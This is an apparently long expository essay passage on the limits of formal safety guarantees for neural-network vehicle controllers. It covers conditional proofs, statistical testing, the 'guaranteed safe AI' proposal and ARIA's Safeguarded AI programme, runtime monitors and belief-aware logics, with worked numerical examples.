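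They also tested the planning program by simulation, with 10,000 runs from each state on their grid and random errors. The results stabilized after a tenth of the runs, so more runs would hardly have changed them. Yet the simulations missed many states from which the rover could crash, because random errors rarely push in the same harmful direction for several seconds, whereas the backward computation searches for the most harmful sequence of errors. The simulation may better estimate how often the rover would crash if real errors are independent from moment to moment, but the worst case matters more if they persist, as errors in estimated position often do.

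In both cases, a computer that solves an equation on a grid finds only an approximate solution, so the result is strictly a proof only if someone also bounds the numerical error.

### The price of a wider set

Guaranteeing safety in a wider set of environments usually requires the vehicle to drive more cautiously. To cover the wet road, where b is 5, the braking car must start to brake at 40 m or keep its speed below 17.3 m/s. To cover ice, where b is 1, it must brake at 200 m or stay below 7.7 m/s (28 km/h). If the network cannot distinguish ice from dry tarmac, it must follow the ice limits on dry roads too.

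A verifier may be unable to prove a network safe for a whole set of environments. The network that brakes at 30 m is unsafe at b = 5, so no correct verifier can prove it safe for a set that includes 5. Even when the network is safe throughout the set, the verifier's bounds may be too loose to show it. Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV, an established tool that encloses the reachable states in simple shapes. For the same rover network and errors, NNV's set of possibly unsafe starting states was 1.9 times as large as theirs over half a second and 3.2 times over two and a half seconds. A developer using NNV would have had to keep the rover out of many places where it was safe.

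Their own method is limited instead by the number of coordinates in the vehicle's state. The rover's state has three, so a grid with 100 points along each has a million points. A vehicle with ten coordinates would need 10²⁰ points.

The rover example also shows how a developer can avoid some of the caution. Lin and colleagues computed, for each state, how long the rover could drive in the dark before a crash became possible, and wrote a rule that switches on the lights just in time. The rule keeps the error small enough for the theorem to apply, so the rover is safe without having its lights on all the time.

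### Chance and ignorance

For many hazards, engineers know not only the limits on a disturbance but also something about which values are more likely, and they can express this with probabilities. They then have to separate two kinds of uncertainty, which Abate describes for models of physical systems under computer control. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. For example, an engineer who does not know whether a car's deceleration is 7 or 8 can find out by testing it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, such as whether a gust will arrive in the next second, and further observations do not reduce it.

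A Markov decision process gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action, regardless of what happened earlier. A fixed network determines the action in each state, so only the next state is left to chance. In an *interval* Markov decision process, the engineers know each probability only to within an interval, whose width represents their ignorance rather than chance in the environment. According to Abate, verifiers also use these models when they replace a complicated system with a simpler one that has finitely many states, and they widen the intervals to account for the error this introduces.

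Suppose a delivery car makes one stop an hour, and the road is either gripping or slippery.

- **On a gripping road** the car always stops safely. The probability that the road is slippery by the next stop is between 0.01 and 0.03.
- **On a slippery road** the car crashes with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2. The road is gripping again by the next stop with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, and otherwise stays slippery.

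To find the highest possible probability of a crash in three stops, a verifier works backwards from the last stop, using the worst values at each step. With one stop left, the probability is 0 on a gripping road and 0.2 on a slippery one. With two left, it is 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006 on a gripping road and 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.26 on a slippery one. With three left, a car on a gripping road crashes with a probability of at most 0.97 × 0.006 + 0.03 × 0.26, or about 1.4%. The best values give about 0.2%.

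For every choice of probabilities within the intervals, the probability of a crash in three stops is guaranteed to be at most 1.4%. An engineer who used only the middle of each interval would get about 0.7% and would not see that the true probability could be twice as high. Observing the road for longer would bring the two bounds closer together, but it would not reduce the risk to zero.

### Fifty-nine good stops

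Engineers often estimate the intervals from samples. Suppose an engineer makes 59 test stops, drawn independently from some distribution of roads, loads and tyres, and the deceleration exceeds 6.67 m/s² every time. Let p be the probability that a stop from this distribution falls short. The probability that all 59 stops succeed is (1 − p)⁵⁹. If p is more than 0.05, this is less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. So either p is at most 0.05 or the test results had less than a 5% chance of occurring. In statistical terms, we have 95% confidence that at least 95% of stops from the same distribution exceed 6.67 m/s². With 58 stops the figure would be about 0.051, which is too high for 95% confidence.

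If the rest of the environment is as modelled, this and the theorem about the network together imply, with 95% confidence, that the car stops before the obstacle on at least 95% of such occasions. The risk scores for the racing car, which came from simulated runs, were guarantees of the same kind.

The second 95% figure is a share of stops, while the first describes the method. If p is more than 0.05, engineers who use this test will wrongly pass the car less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that there is a 95% chance that this particular car is good enough. If 90 of 100 cars fall short on 6% of stops and the other 10 on only 1%, about 2.3 of the 90 and 5.5 of the 10 would be expected to pass the test, so roughly 30% of the cars that pass would be bad. To get a probability for her own car, the engineer has to say how likely each value of p was before the test. If she considered every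 value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the probability that p is at most 0.05 would be about 95.4%.

The guarantee is also weak for a safety claim. A car that fails on 5% of stops and makes ten stops a day has a 40% chance of failing at least once on any given day. The engineer would need 2,995 successes in a row to show with the same confidence that at least 99.9% of stops are good.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening. They conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles on similar roads. The test supports this only weakly, because a vehicle that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of completing it. With 95% confidence, the test shows only that the rate is below about three failures per million miles.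 Dalrymple and colleagues add that their conclusion might stop holding if other drivers became used to autonomous vehicles and drove more aggressively around them.

A first icy day affects the 59-stop guarantee in a similar way. If the engineer made all her stops in summer, her claim about the summer distribution is as well supported as before, but it does not apply to stops on ice. Every stop that morning could fail without contradicting it.

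She could instead choose her test days at random from the whole year. Suppose 3% of the year's stops are on ice, and the car fails on all of those and no others. Then 97% of the stops are good, so the guarantee of at least 95% is true. But the guarantee is an average over the year, so it doesn't help someone standing in front of the car on an icy morning. The test might also fail to reveal the problem, since there is about a 17% chance that none of 59 random stops would be on ice.

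Her stops must also be independent. If she made all 59 on one morning, they would share the same weather, so she would learn a lot about the brakes but have only one observation of the weather.

### Assumptions about assumptions

Each of these methods replaces one assumption with others. An engineer who no longer assumes that b is 8 assumes instead that it lies between 7 and 9. She may justify this range with her test stops, but then she assumes that they were independent and that the next stop will come from the same distribution. She could collect evidence for that too, but the evidence would have its own assumptions, so however far the engineers extend the proof, it will always depend on something they haven't proved.

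A natural reply is that weaker assumptions are easier to know. An assumption that holds in every environment where another does, and in more besides, is at least as probable. For example, an imprecise test rig can establish that a value is between 7 and 9 but not that it is exactly 8. The regress does no harm if it soon reaches an assumption that people can check without another theorem, such as by reading the thermometer on a heated indoor track.

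I think this reply works for quantities the engineers have already identified, but less well for phenomena they have left out. For example, ranges for all the racing car's fitted constants would not have covered the missing laser rays.

A replacement assumption is not always weaker than the original. "At least 95% of stops exceed 6.67" is a weaker claim about the brakes than "all stops exceed 6.67". But to apply it to the next stop, the engineer must also assume that this stop comes from the tested distribution, which the original did not require. This extra assumption may also be harder to check, because no single reading shows that the distribution has changed, whereas a single reading of 6 refutes "all stops exceed 6.67".

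Weakening an assumption is also useful only while a proof still exists. For the car that commands full braking at 30 m, the weakest sufficient assumption about the brakes is b ≥ 6.67. An engineer who cannot establish this bound needs a different network, a lower speed limit or a drier road.

### A world model for advanced AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose making much more powerful AI systems safe by the same means, an approach they call *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee is again conditional on the environment model, which now covers everything that an advanced AI system might affect. It may be a proof that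 the system never breaks the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for a world model that handles both Bayesian uncertainty, which people can express as probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which they cannot. Where feasible, the model should include more possible effects than can really occur. The paper grades kinds of world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

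| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: the training data and the design contain the assumptions implicitly |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A learned source of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the fundamental laws of physics |
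| 5 | None: the specification must hold in every possible world |

A Level 5 guarantee assumes nothing about the environment, so it would end the regress. It could suit a specification that concerns only a system's own outputs. It cannot work for a moving car, because in some possible worlds the brakes do nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that different parts of a system may need different levels, with stricter models for its engineering than for the people it deals with.

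They describe several ways to build a world model. Engineers can write one by hand where the environment is known or controllable, as they have for aircraft and self-driving cars. Language models could write programs that describe a system, for people to inspect. A learning system could also keep many theories at once and weight each by its probability given the data. This guards against being confidently wrong in new situations, though the system usually has to approximate the probabilities because calculating them exactly is infeasible. The most ambitious approach they describe would derive the model from physics, whose best theories they believe are completely accurate in certain domains. The specification would then also require the system to stay within those domains.

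Dalrymple and colleagues place handwritten models at Level 4 or 5, which seems too generous. One of their examples for self-driving cars is a 2020 paper by Ivanov and colleagues, whose verified racing cars hit walls when reflections hid the walls from the scanner. They point out that a handwritten model's assumptions are easy to read, but nobody had derived that scanner model from the laws of physics. The levels rank models by what they would give users if correct, without measuring how likely they are to be correct.

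Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that an AI system cannot prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it becomes. They propose hardware that runs only programs with a proof that they meet a specification, and machines that check such proofs before acting. For example, a DNA synthesiser would not operate without a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that the deployed programs would be neural networks, which appear too messy to verify. Instead, AI systems would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would rewrite these as ordinary code with proofs.

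They also claim that people can precisely model the behaviour of "physical, digital, and social systems" in formal terms. Their argument depends on this, because a proof rules out only behaviours of the model. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both Tegmark and Omohundro, note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. They propose verifying the hardware against physics as well, which replaces assumptions about the hardware with assumptions about the physics.

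### Objections and replies

Critics have objected most strongly to the claims about biology. A proof that a DNA sequence is harmless would need a model of what it does in a living body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares what such proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He says that the function of much human genetic material is still unknown, and that the task would also require quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this, writing that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells, which people have to learn from data.

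Their general answer to the objection that the world is too complex has three parts. First, the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model makes its first error at any given step, given no earlier errors, is at most ε, then a system proved safe for n steps should be safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls quickly as n grows. For 99% safety over a million steps, ε would have to be about one in a hundred million, and nobody can measure a world model's error that precisely.

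The second part of their argument is that a dangerous AI system would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because a model good enough to find one harmful plan that works may not be good enough for a verifier, who has to rule out every harmful plan, including those that depend on facts nobody has thought of.

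Finally, they say that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. I find this the best of the three replies. It is a good reason to write assumptions down, so that people can criticise and check them. But strategies can differ in how much they assume. A test on a real road doesn't need a theory of reflections, though it does assume that later roads will resemble the tested one.

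The problem is most acute for human behaviour. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach, and in the online discussion one reader asked how anyone could soundly over-approximate human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues' method would be to assign each person a set of possible behaviours and prove safety for all of them. This avoids having to predict what people will do, but as with road conditions, a wider set makes safety harder to prove. If the set includes everything a person might do after talking to a persuasive machine, there may be no useful machine that can be proved safe.

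Another commenter called it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible. The commenter approved of monitoring systems while they run, but thought it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That objection is wrong for conditional guarantees, because monitoring can check whether the "if" part holds. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring because a model's assumptions may hold only part of the time. The objection is fairer when applied to claims that something is "provably impossible".

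Some critics also think the proposal promises a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. This is a more modest claim than zero failures, but the limit still holds only relative to the world model.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the first director of the programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposals.

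Nine teams received funding to try this in particular fields, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford project concerns Britain's electricity grid, where millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries could adjust their power use. Learning agents could coordinate these devices, but grid operators have not adopted such agents because they lack safety guarantees. The team set out to write rigorous safety specifications and test problems for the agents.

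ARIA has since changed course twice. In November 2025, it ended its search for a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. The agency moved £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. Later it dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, and made cybersecurity the programme's main focus. Existing projects will continue to their planned end. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA again gives the pace of AI progress as the reason, and says that events have disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director,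 and Dalrymple remains an adviser.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that countries are now less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. The programme now aims to let many AI agents write software and prove it correct, while people check the specifications and assumptions. She cites an American military research programme in which verified software, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter.

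ARIA did not cite the difficulty of building world models of physical systems as a reason for the change, so the change is not evidence for the critics on that point. But it leaves their objection largely untested, because software has the kind of well-defined interface that makes an environment model easiest to write, while a power grid, a hospital or a street does not. Ammann still plans to move on to physical systems, and lists how quickly this can happen as an open question. She expects that it may not be possible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and proposes training certificate functions instead. For scientific models with uncertain causes, such as those of climate and epidemics, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness. Smith had argued in 1985 that a proof of correctness could show only that descriptions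 were consistent with each other.

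## Checking the assumptions while the system runs

A proof applies only in the environments it covers, so someone has to check whether the vehicle is in one of them. A brake test before a trip helps, but ice may form an hour later. A monitor is a program that keeps checking while the vehicle operates, by comparing measurements with what the environment model allows. If they disagree, the monitor can raise an alarm or hand control to a fallback controller, such as one that stops the car.

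### Deriving the checks from the model

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives these checks from the verified model by proof. Engineers writing them by hand might leave out a condition that the safety proof needs. The paper's running example is a water tank that must never overflow. The tank holds at most m litres, and the flow into it, f, lies between −1 and 1 litre per second, where a negative flow drains it. The controller chooses a new flow at least every ε seconds. When the tank holds x litres, the verified controller may choose a flow of at most (m − x)/ε, because a larger one could overfill the tank before the next choice.

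Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the level is 9.5, and the controller chooses once a second, so that it may choose at most 0.5 litres per second. The method provides three monitors:

- **The controller monitor** checks each command before it reaches the valves. If the command is 0.8, the monitor discards it and substitutes a flow that the proof covers.
- **The model monitor** checks whether the model could have produced the change between two successive measurements. After one second at a flow of 0.4, the level should be 9.9. Any other reading means that something outside the model has happened, such as a leak.
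- **The prediction monitor** checks whether a deviation from the model, up to a stated limit, could make the next state unsafe. If the valves may let in 0.2 litres per second more than commanded, a flow of 0.4 could raise the level to 10.1, so the fallback takes over.

The controller monitor does not depend on how the controller chose its command. Developers can therefore prove a simple controller safe, run an unverified neural network in its place, and discard any command that the simple controller would not have allowed.

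The model monitor starts from a logical formula. Let α be one cycle of the model, x the old values of its variables and x⁺ the new ones. The formula ⟨α⟩(x = x⁺) states that at least one run of α leads from the old values to the new ones. It contains differential equations, which are hard to evaluate on board, so a theorem prover simplifies it in advance. Any condition that the prover cannot establish in advance becomes arithmetic for the monitor to do on the measurements. For the tank, with t⁺ the time since the last choice, this leaves

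−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, describes checking assumptions at run time as finishing the proof with concrete measurements. Mitsch and Platzer evaluate the monitor's conditions using intervals that contain the exact values, so rounding can make the monitor stricter but never more lenient.

If the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of successive measurements passes the model monitor, then the current state provably meets the specification. The user no longer has to assume that the environment has matched the model up to now, because the monitor has checked it. The proof still covers the next second only if the environment matches the model then too.

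No real tank satisfies x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ exactly, so a monitor for the ideal model would trigger the fallback far too often. Engineers have to add tolerances to the model and prove safety with them included. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) does this for sensors and actuators with bounded errors. The monitor cannot measure the true state, so it checks the model indirectly, using how the readings change over time. The error bounds are also assumptions, and a sensor that drifts slowly beyond its bound might still produce readings that fit the model.

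### When an alarm comes too late

Monitoring the specification itself, the most obvious choice, detects an overflow of the tank only after it has happened. Mitsch and Platzer contrast this with ordinary software, which can often stop and handle an error when a check fails. A physical system cannot go back and try something else.

The model monitor usually reacts earlier, but not always early enough. The fallback can replace a bad command before it reaches the valves, but a physical fault can be detected only by its effects. Suppose a valve sticks open and lets in 1 litre per second when the command was 0.4. If the tank held 5 litres, the next reading is 6 instead of 5.4, which leaves plenty of time to respond. If it held 9.5 litres, it overflows before the next reading. Mitsch and Platzer's theorem about recovering from such a fault applies only if the fallback takes over the moment the fault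 begins.

The prediction monitor is meant to close this gap, but someone has to specify how far the real system can deviate from the model. Mitsch and Platzer accept that no guarantee is possible if the deviation is unlimited. In that case, the monitors detect deviations only when measurements are taken, and the fallback provides only best-effort protection.

The braking car's proof assumes a deceleration of at least 6.67 m/s², but the monitor cannot check this while the car is cruising towards the obstacle, because it can only judge grip once the car brakes. On the wet road, every check passes until the car starts braking 30 m from the obstacle. After a tenth of a second of full braking, its speed should be at most 19.33 m/s, but it is 19.5 m/s, so the monitor correctly raises an alarm. By then the car is 28 m from the obstacle and needs 38 m to stop.

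The car can avoid this problem by testing the assumption before depending on it. If it had braked briefly at 60 m, the same alarm would have left it 58 m to stop. For every assumption, developers therefore have to ask when the vehicle will first produce evidence about it and whether the vehicle could still act safely then.

### Combining uncertain monitors

Measurements often leave it unclear whether an assumption holds. For these cases, Ruchkin and colleagues propose confidence composition, which has three steps.

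1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, and write down a logical formula over them that guarantees safety. Often the formula is simply that they all hold.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it holds, and calibrate the monitor on recorded runs.
3. Combine the outputs with a function that suits the formula.

The second step uses Platt scaling, a standard technique that adjusts the logarithm of the odds using two numbers fitted to the recorded runs. If the fit halves the logarithm, an output of 0.90 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). This correction would be right if the monitor's assumption had held only three quarters of the time when it gave 0.90. Developers can also weight the fit to penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence.

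Suppose two calibrated monitors output probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 that their respective assumptions hold, and safety requires both assumptions. If the assumptions are independent, both hold with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Without independence, Adams's bound still limits the probability that at least one fails to 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, so both hold with probability at least 0.85. The two results are close because both outputs are high. With outputs of 0.6 and 0.5, the product is 0.30 but the guaranteed minimum is only 0.10.

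Ruchkin and colleagues say that assuming independence is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. The reverse seems true when two assumptions must both hold. Suppose they hold with probabilities 0.90 and 0.95, which multiply to 0.855. If the same rain violates both, they also tend to hold together, so the true probability that both hold may be as high as 0.90 and the product is too cautious. The warning does fit redundant sensors, where only one has to work. With the same two probabilities, at least one sensor works with a probability of 0.995 if they fail independently, but perhaps only 0.95 if they fail together.

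### From the assumptions to safety

An operator wants to know how probable safety is, not how probable the assumptions are. Ruchkin and colleagues measure a monitor's expected calibration error, which is the average gap between its output and the true probability given that output. They prove that the combined monitor's expected calibration error in predicting safety is at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃, where

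- e₁ is the largest share of safe runs among the real runs that the model leaves out,
- e₂ is the largest share of safe runs among the modelled runs that violate the assumptions, and
- e₃ is the combined monitor's expected calibration error in predicting whether the assumptions hold.

The first two terms account for vehicles that may be safe even when their assumptions fail, since the monitor's confidence is then too low. These terms can be large. For example, if none of the verified racing cars' runs in the uncovered hallway fitted the model, e₁ would be the share of those runs that were safe, about 0.64, and the bound would be almost useless.

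Weaker conditions are enough if the only goal is to avoid overconfidence. If verification succeeded under the assumptions, and the combined monitor never overestimates the probability that they hold by more than e, then its estimate never exceeds the probability of safety by more than e. This bound does not include e₁ and e₂ because the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so safety is at least as probable as the assumptions.

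A small e is harder to guarantee. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the two monitors' largest calibration errors. Under some independence conditions, Ruchkin and colleagues prove that when the product of the monitors' outputs is x, both assumptions hold with probability at least (x − δ₁)(x − δ₂), provided x is larger than both errors. For x = 0.855, the bound is 0.73 if both monitors are perfectly calibrated and 0.65 if each has a calibration error of up to 0.05.

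### Two trials in simulation

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems with neural controllers. The first is the mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb one hill to gather enough speed for another. The car counts as safe if it reaches the top within 110 steps. One assumption limits its starting position and sensor noise, and the other is that it moves as modelled on the gentler of two possible slopes. The second system is an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline, which counts as safe if it stays between 10 and 50 m from the pipeline for the next 30 seconds. One assumption limits its position and heading, and the other is that it responds as modelled, which a stuck fin prevents in about a third of runs.

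The table gives the expected calibration error in predicting safety, where lower is better.

| Monitor | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First assumption alone | 0.285 | 0.111 |
| Second assumption alone | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| Product of the two | 0.129 | 0.107 |

On the mountain car, the product roughly halved the error. On the underwater vehicle, it improved on the first monitor by only 0.004, and the results varied by 0.03 to 0.04 across random splits of the data, so the gain may be due to chance. Given one safe moment and one unsafe one, the product ranked the safe one higher about 82% of the time, compared with 80% for the first monitor and 66% for the second. These figures come from 3,880 moments in only 194 runs.

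The researchers then recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. For the underwater vehicle, the product stopped overestimating safety, but its expected error rose to 0.31, higher than that of either monitor alone. For the mountain car, the product's worst overestimate barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.176. The second monitor had become more cautious on average, but less cautious when its output was 90% or more, which is when an operator is most likely to act on it. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using confidence monitors for early warning and not as the final judge of safety.

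These simulations support the method more strongly than the theorems do. For the mountain car, the measured errors of the single monitors were so large that the theorem about products could not guarantee an expected error below 0.53 in predicting whether the assumptions held, but the measured error was only 0.087. The assumptions were also well chosen for predicting danger. When they failed, the mountain car was safe only 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle 6%. In the hallway, a failed assumption would have been a much weaker sign of danger.

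### Letting the analysis find the assumption

Nobody can write down everything that might affect a camera image, so *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) leaves the camera and its neural network out of its analysis of an aircraft that taxis by camera. The remaining model has finitely many states and covers only the steering controller and the aircraft's motion. An algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states to find which sequences of position estimates would keep the aircraft on the taxiway. These sequences define the *weakest* assumption about perception that guarantees safety, meaning that the system is safe if and only if the camera and network satisfy it.

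Suppose the taxiway has a left, a centre and a right lane. The controller moves the aircraft one lane right when the estimate is "left", one lane left when it is "right", and straight ahead when it is "centre". The weakest assumption is that the estimate is never "left" when the aircraft is in the right lane, and never "right" when it is in the left lane. The network does not have to be accurate, because every other mistake is harmless.

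While the aircraft is moving, however, the monitor has only the network's estimates of the lane, not the true lane. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also derive an assumption about the estimates alone. Suppose the aircraft starts in the left or centre lane, and the first two estimates are both "left". The second command takes it into the right lane if it started on the left, but off the taxiway if it started in the centre. The monitor cannot distinguish these cases, so it must reject the second "left". An assumption about the estimates alone is therefore stricter and will sometimes stop an aircraft that was in no danger. Păsăreanu and colleagues use the network's error rates from tests to calculate how often a monitor would find a violation.

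The monitor can reject an estimate before the controller acts on it, so it doesn't have to wait for physical effects. It also replaces assumptions about light, weather and lenses with a condition on a short list of outputs. The assumptions about the starting lane and the aircraft's response to steering remain. If the aircraft skids, it may leave the taxiway even if the monitor accepts every estimate.

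### What the controller believes

Like the engineers and operators discussed so far, a controller has something like beliefs, since it responds to its estimate of the world. *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* (Martins, Platzer and Leite, 2019) presents a logic that distinguishes the world from an agent's beliefs about it ("doxastic" means concerning belief). In this logic, an agent believes a statement if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible. The real situation may not be among them, so a belief can be false.

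Martins and colleagues use the example of a simplified aircraft that climbs or descends at 1,000 feet per second and chooses between the two at least once a second. It must stay above the ground, so a simple rule lets it descend only when its altitude is above 1,000 feet. But the pilot knows the altitude only through an altimeter. Suppose the altimeter reads 1,150 feet and may be wrong by up to 200. The true altitude could be as low as 950 feet, and a one-second descent would then end in a crash. Martins and colleagues therefore let the aircraft descend only if the pilot believes that the reading minus the largest possible error is above 1,000 feet. Here that figure is 950, so the aircraft must climb. They proved that a simplified controller with this kind of rule is safe.

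The pilot's belief about the altitude is part of the system that the theorem describes, whereas the engineer's belief that the altimeter is never wrong by more than 200 feet is an assumption of the theorem. If the altimeter sticks, both beliefs may be false and the guarantee no longer applies. Martins and colleagues cite three accidents, which killed 574 people in all, where sensor failures that were not critical in themselves gave pilots false beliefs. The project page *Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* gives the example of Air France flight 447, whose only mechanical problem was a temporary malfunction of its speed sensors.

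The engineer's conclusion can also be true when the controller's estimate is wrong. If the braking car's distance estimate is off by 2 m, an engineer who allowed for that error can still know that the car will stop.

*A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow, 2022) describes a car that corrects a false belief in time. The car is about to turn across the path of an oncoming one, and should do so only if the other car is fast and will soon be past. In this toy world, fast cars are red and slow ones blue, but the colour sensor swaps the colours at a distance. At first the car is certain of the wrong colour and plans the wrong manoeuvre. It does not have to decide until it is one step closer, when the sensor works properly and the car revises its belief. Rakow proves that an algorithm can determine whether a system could form beliefs in a way that lets it reach its goals.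 This result is relative to a model of the setting, so the guarantee is again conditional.

The logic in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Rakow, 2023) has an operator, read as "the car believes that it knows", that can apply to a false statement. Rakow adds that "hard beliefs" would be a better name for a system's stored knowledge, because the system has no access to the ground truth. This is sensible advice to designers, who might otherwise treat a database entry as a fact, but it does not show that machines cannot have knowledge. Engineers also have only their evidence about the road's grip, and the traditional analysis of knowledge requires a belief to be true and justified but does not require the believer to be able to confirm its truth independently.

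### What a passing check is worth

A monitor's output, unlike a verifier's "safe" result, can differ between ice and dry tarmac, so it can help make the operator's belief about the road sensitive, meaning that she would not hold it if it were false. If the car brakes briefly at 60 m and slows as the model predicts, she has evidence about this road this morning. If the car does not slow as predicted, she has found a defeater that no design review could have supplied.

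A monitor for a verification assumption checks one of the conditions the safety proof relies on, so its output is relevant to whether the guarantee holds. Ruchkin and colleagues point out that many existing monitors report that something is unusual without showing whether it matters. For example, an odd-looking image of a stop sign may or may not affect a guarantee against collisions.

Monitors check only quantities that somebody put into the model, but they can detect a failure whose cause nobody foresaw if it affects one of the quantities they check. A model monitor would react to a leak, a stuck valve or a visitor adding or removing water, because each makes the water level differ from what the model predicts. Similarly, a monitor that compared the racing car's scans with the shape of the hallway might have detected the missing rays even if its designers had never thought of reflections.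 But monitors will miss a problem if the model has no variable for it and it doesn't affect any variable the model does have. For example, if the tank's supports are rusting, checks on water level and flow will keep passing until the supports fail.

A confidence monitor also depends on the runs that its developers used to calibrate it. The 99.4% confidence after a "good" report from the grip sensor assumed that nine roads in ten have enough grip. If the operator takes the car to a mountain town where only half the roads do, the sensor works as before, but a "good" report now justifies only 95.2% confidence, and trusting it is more than eight times as likely to be a mistake. The display will still show 99.4% until someone collects new data in the town and recalibrates the monitor.
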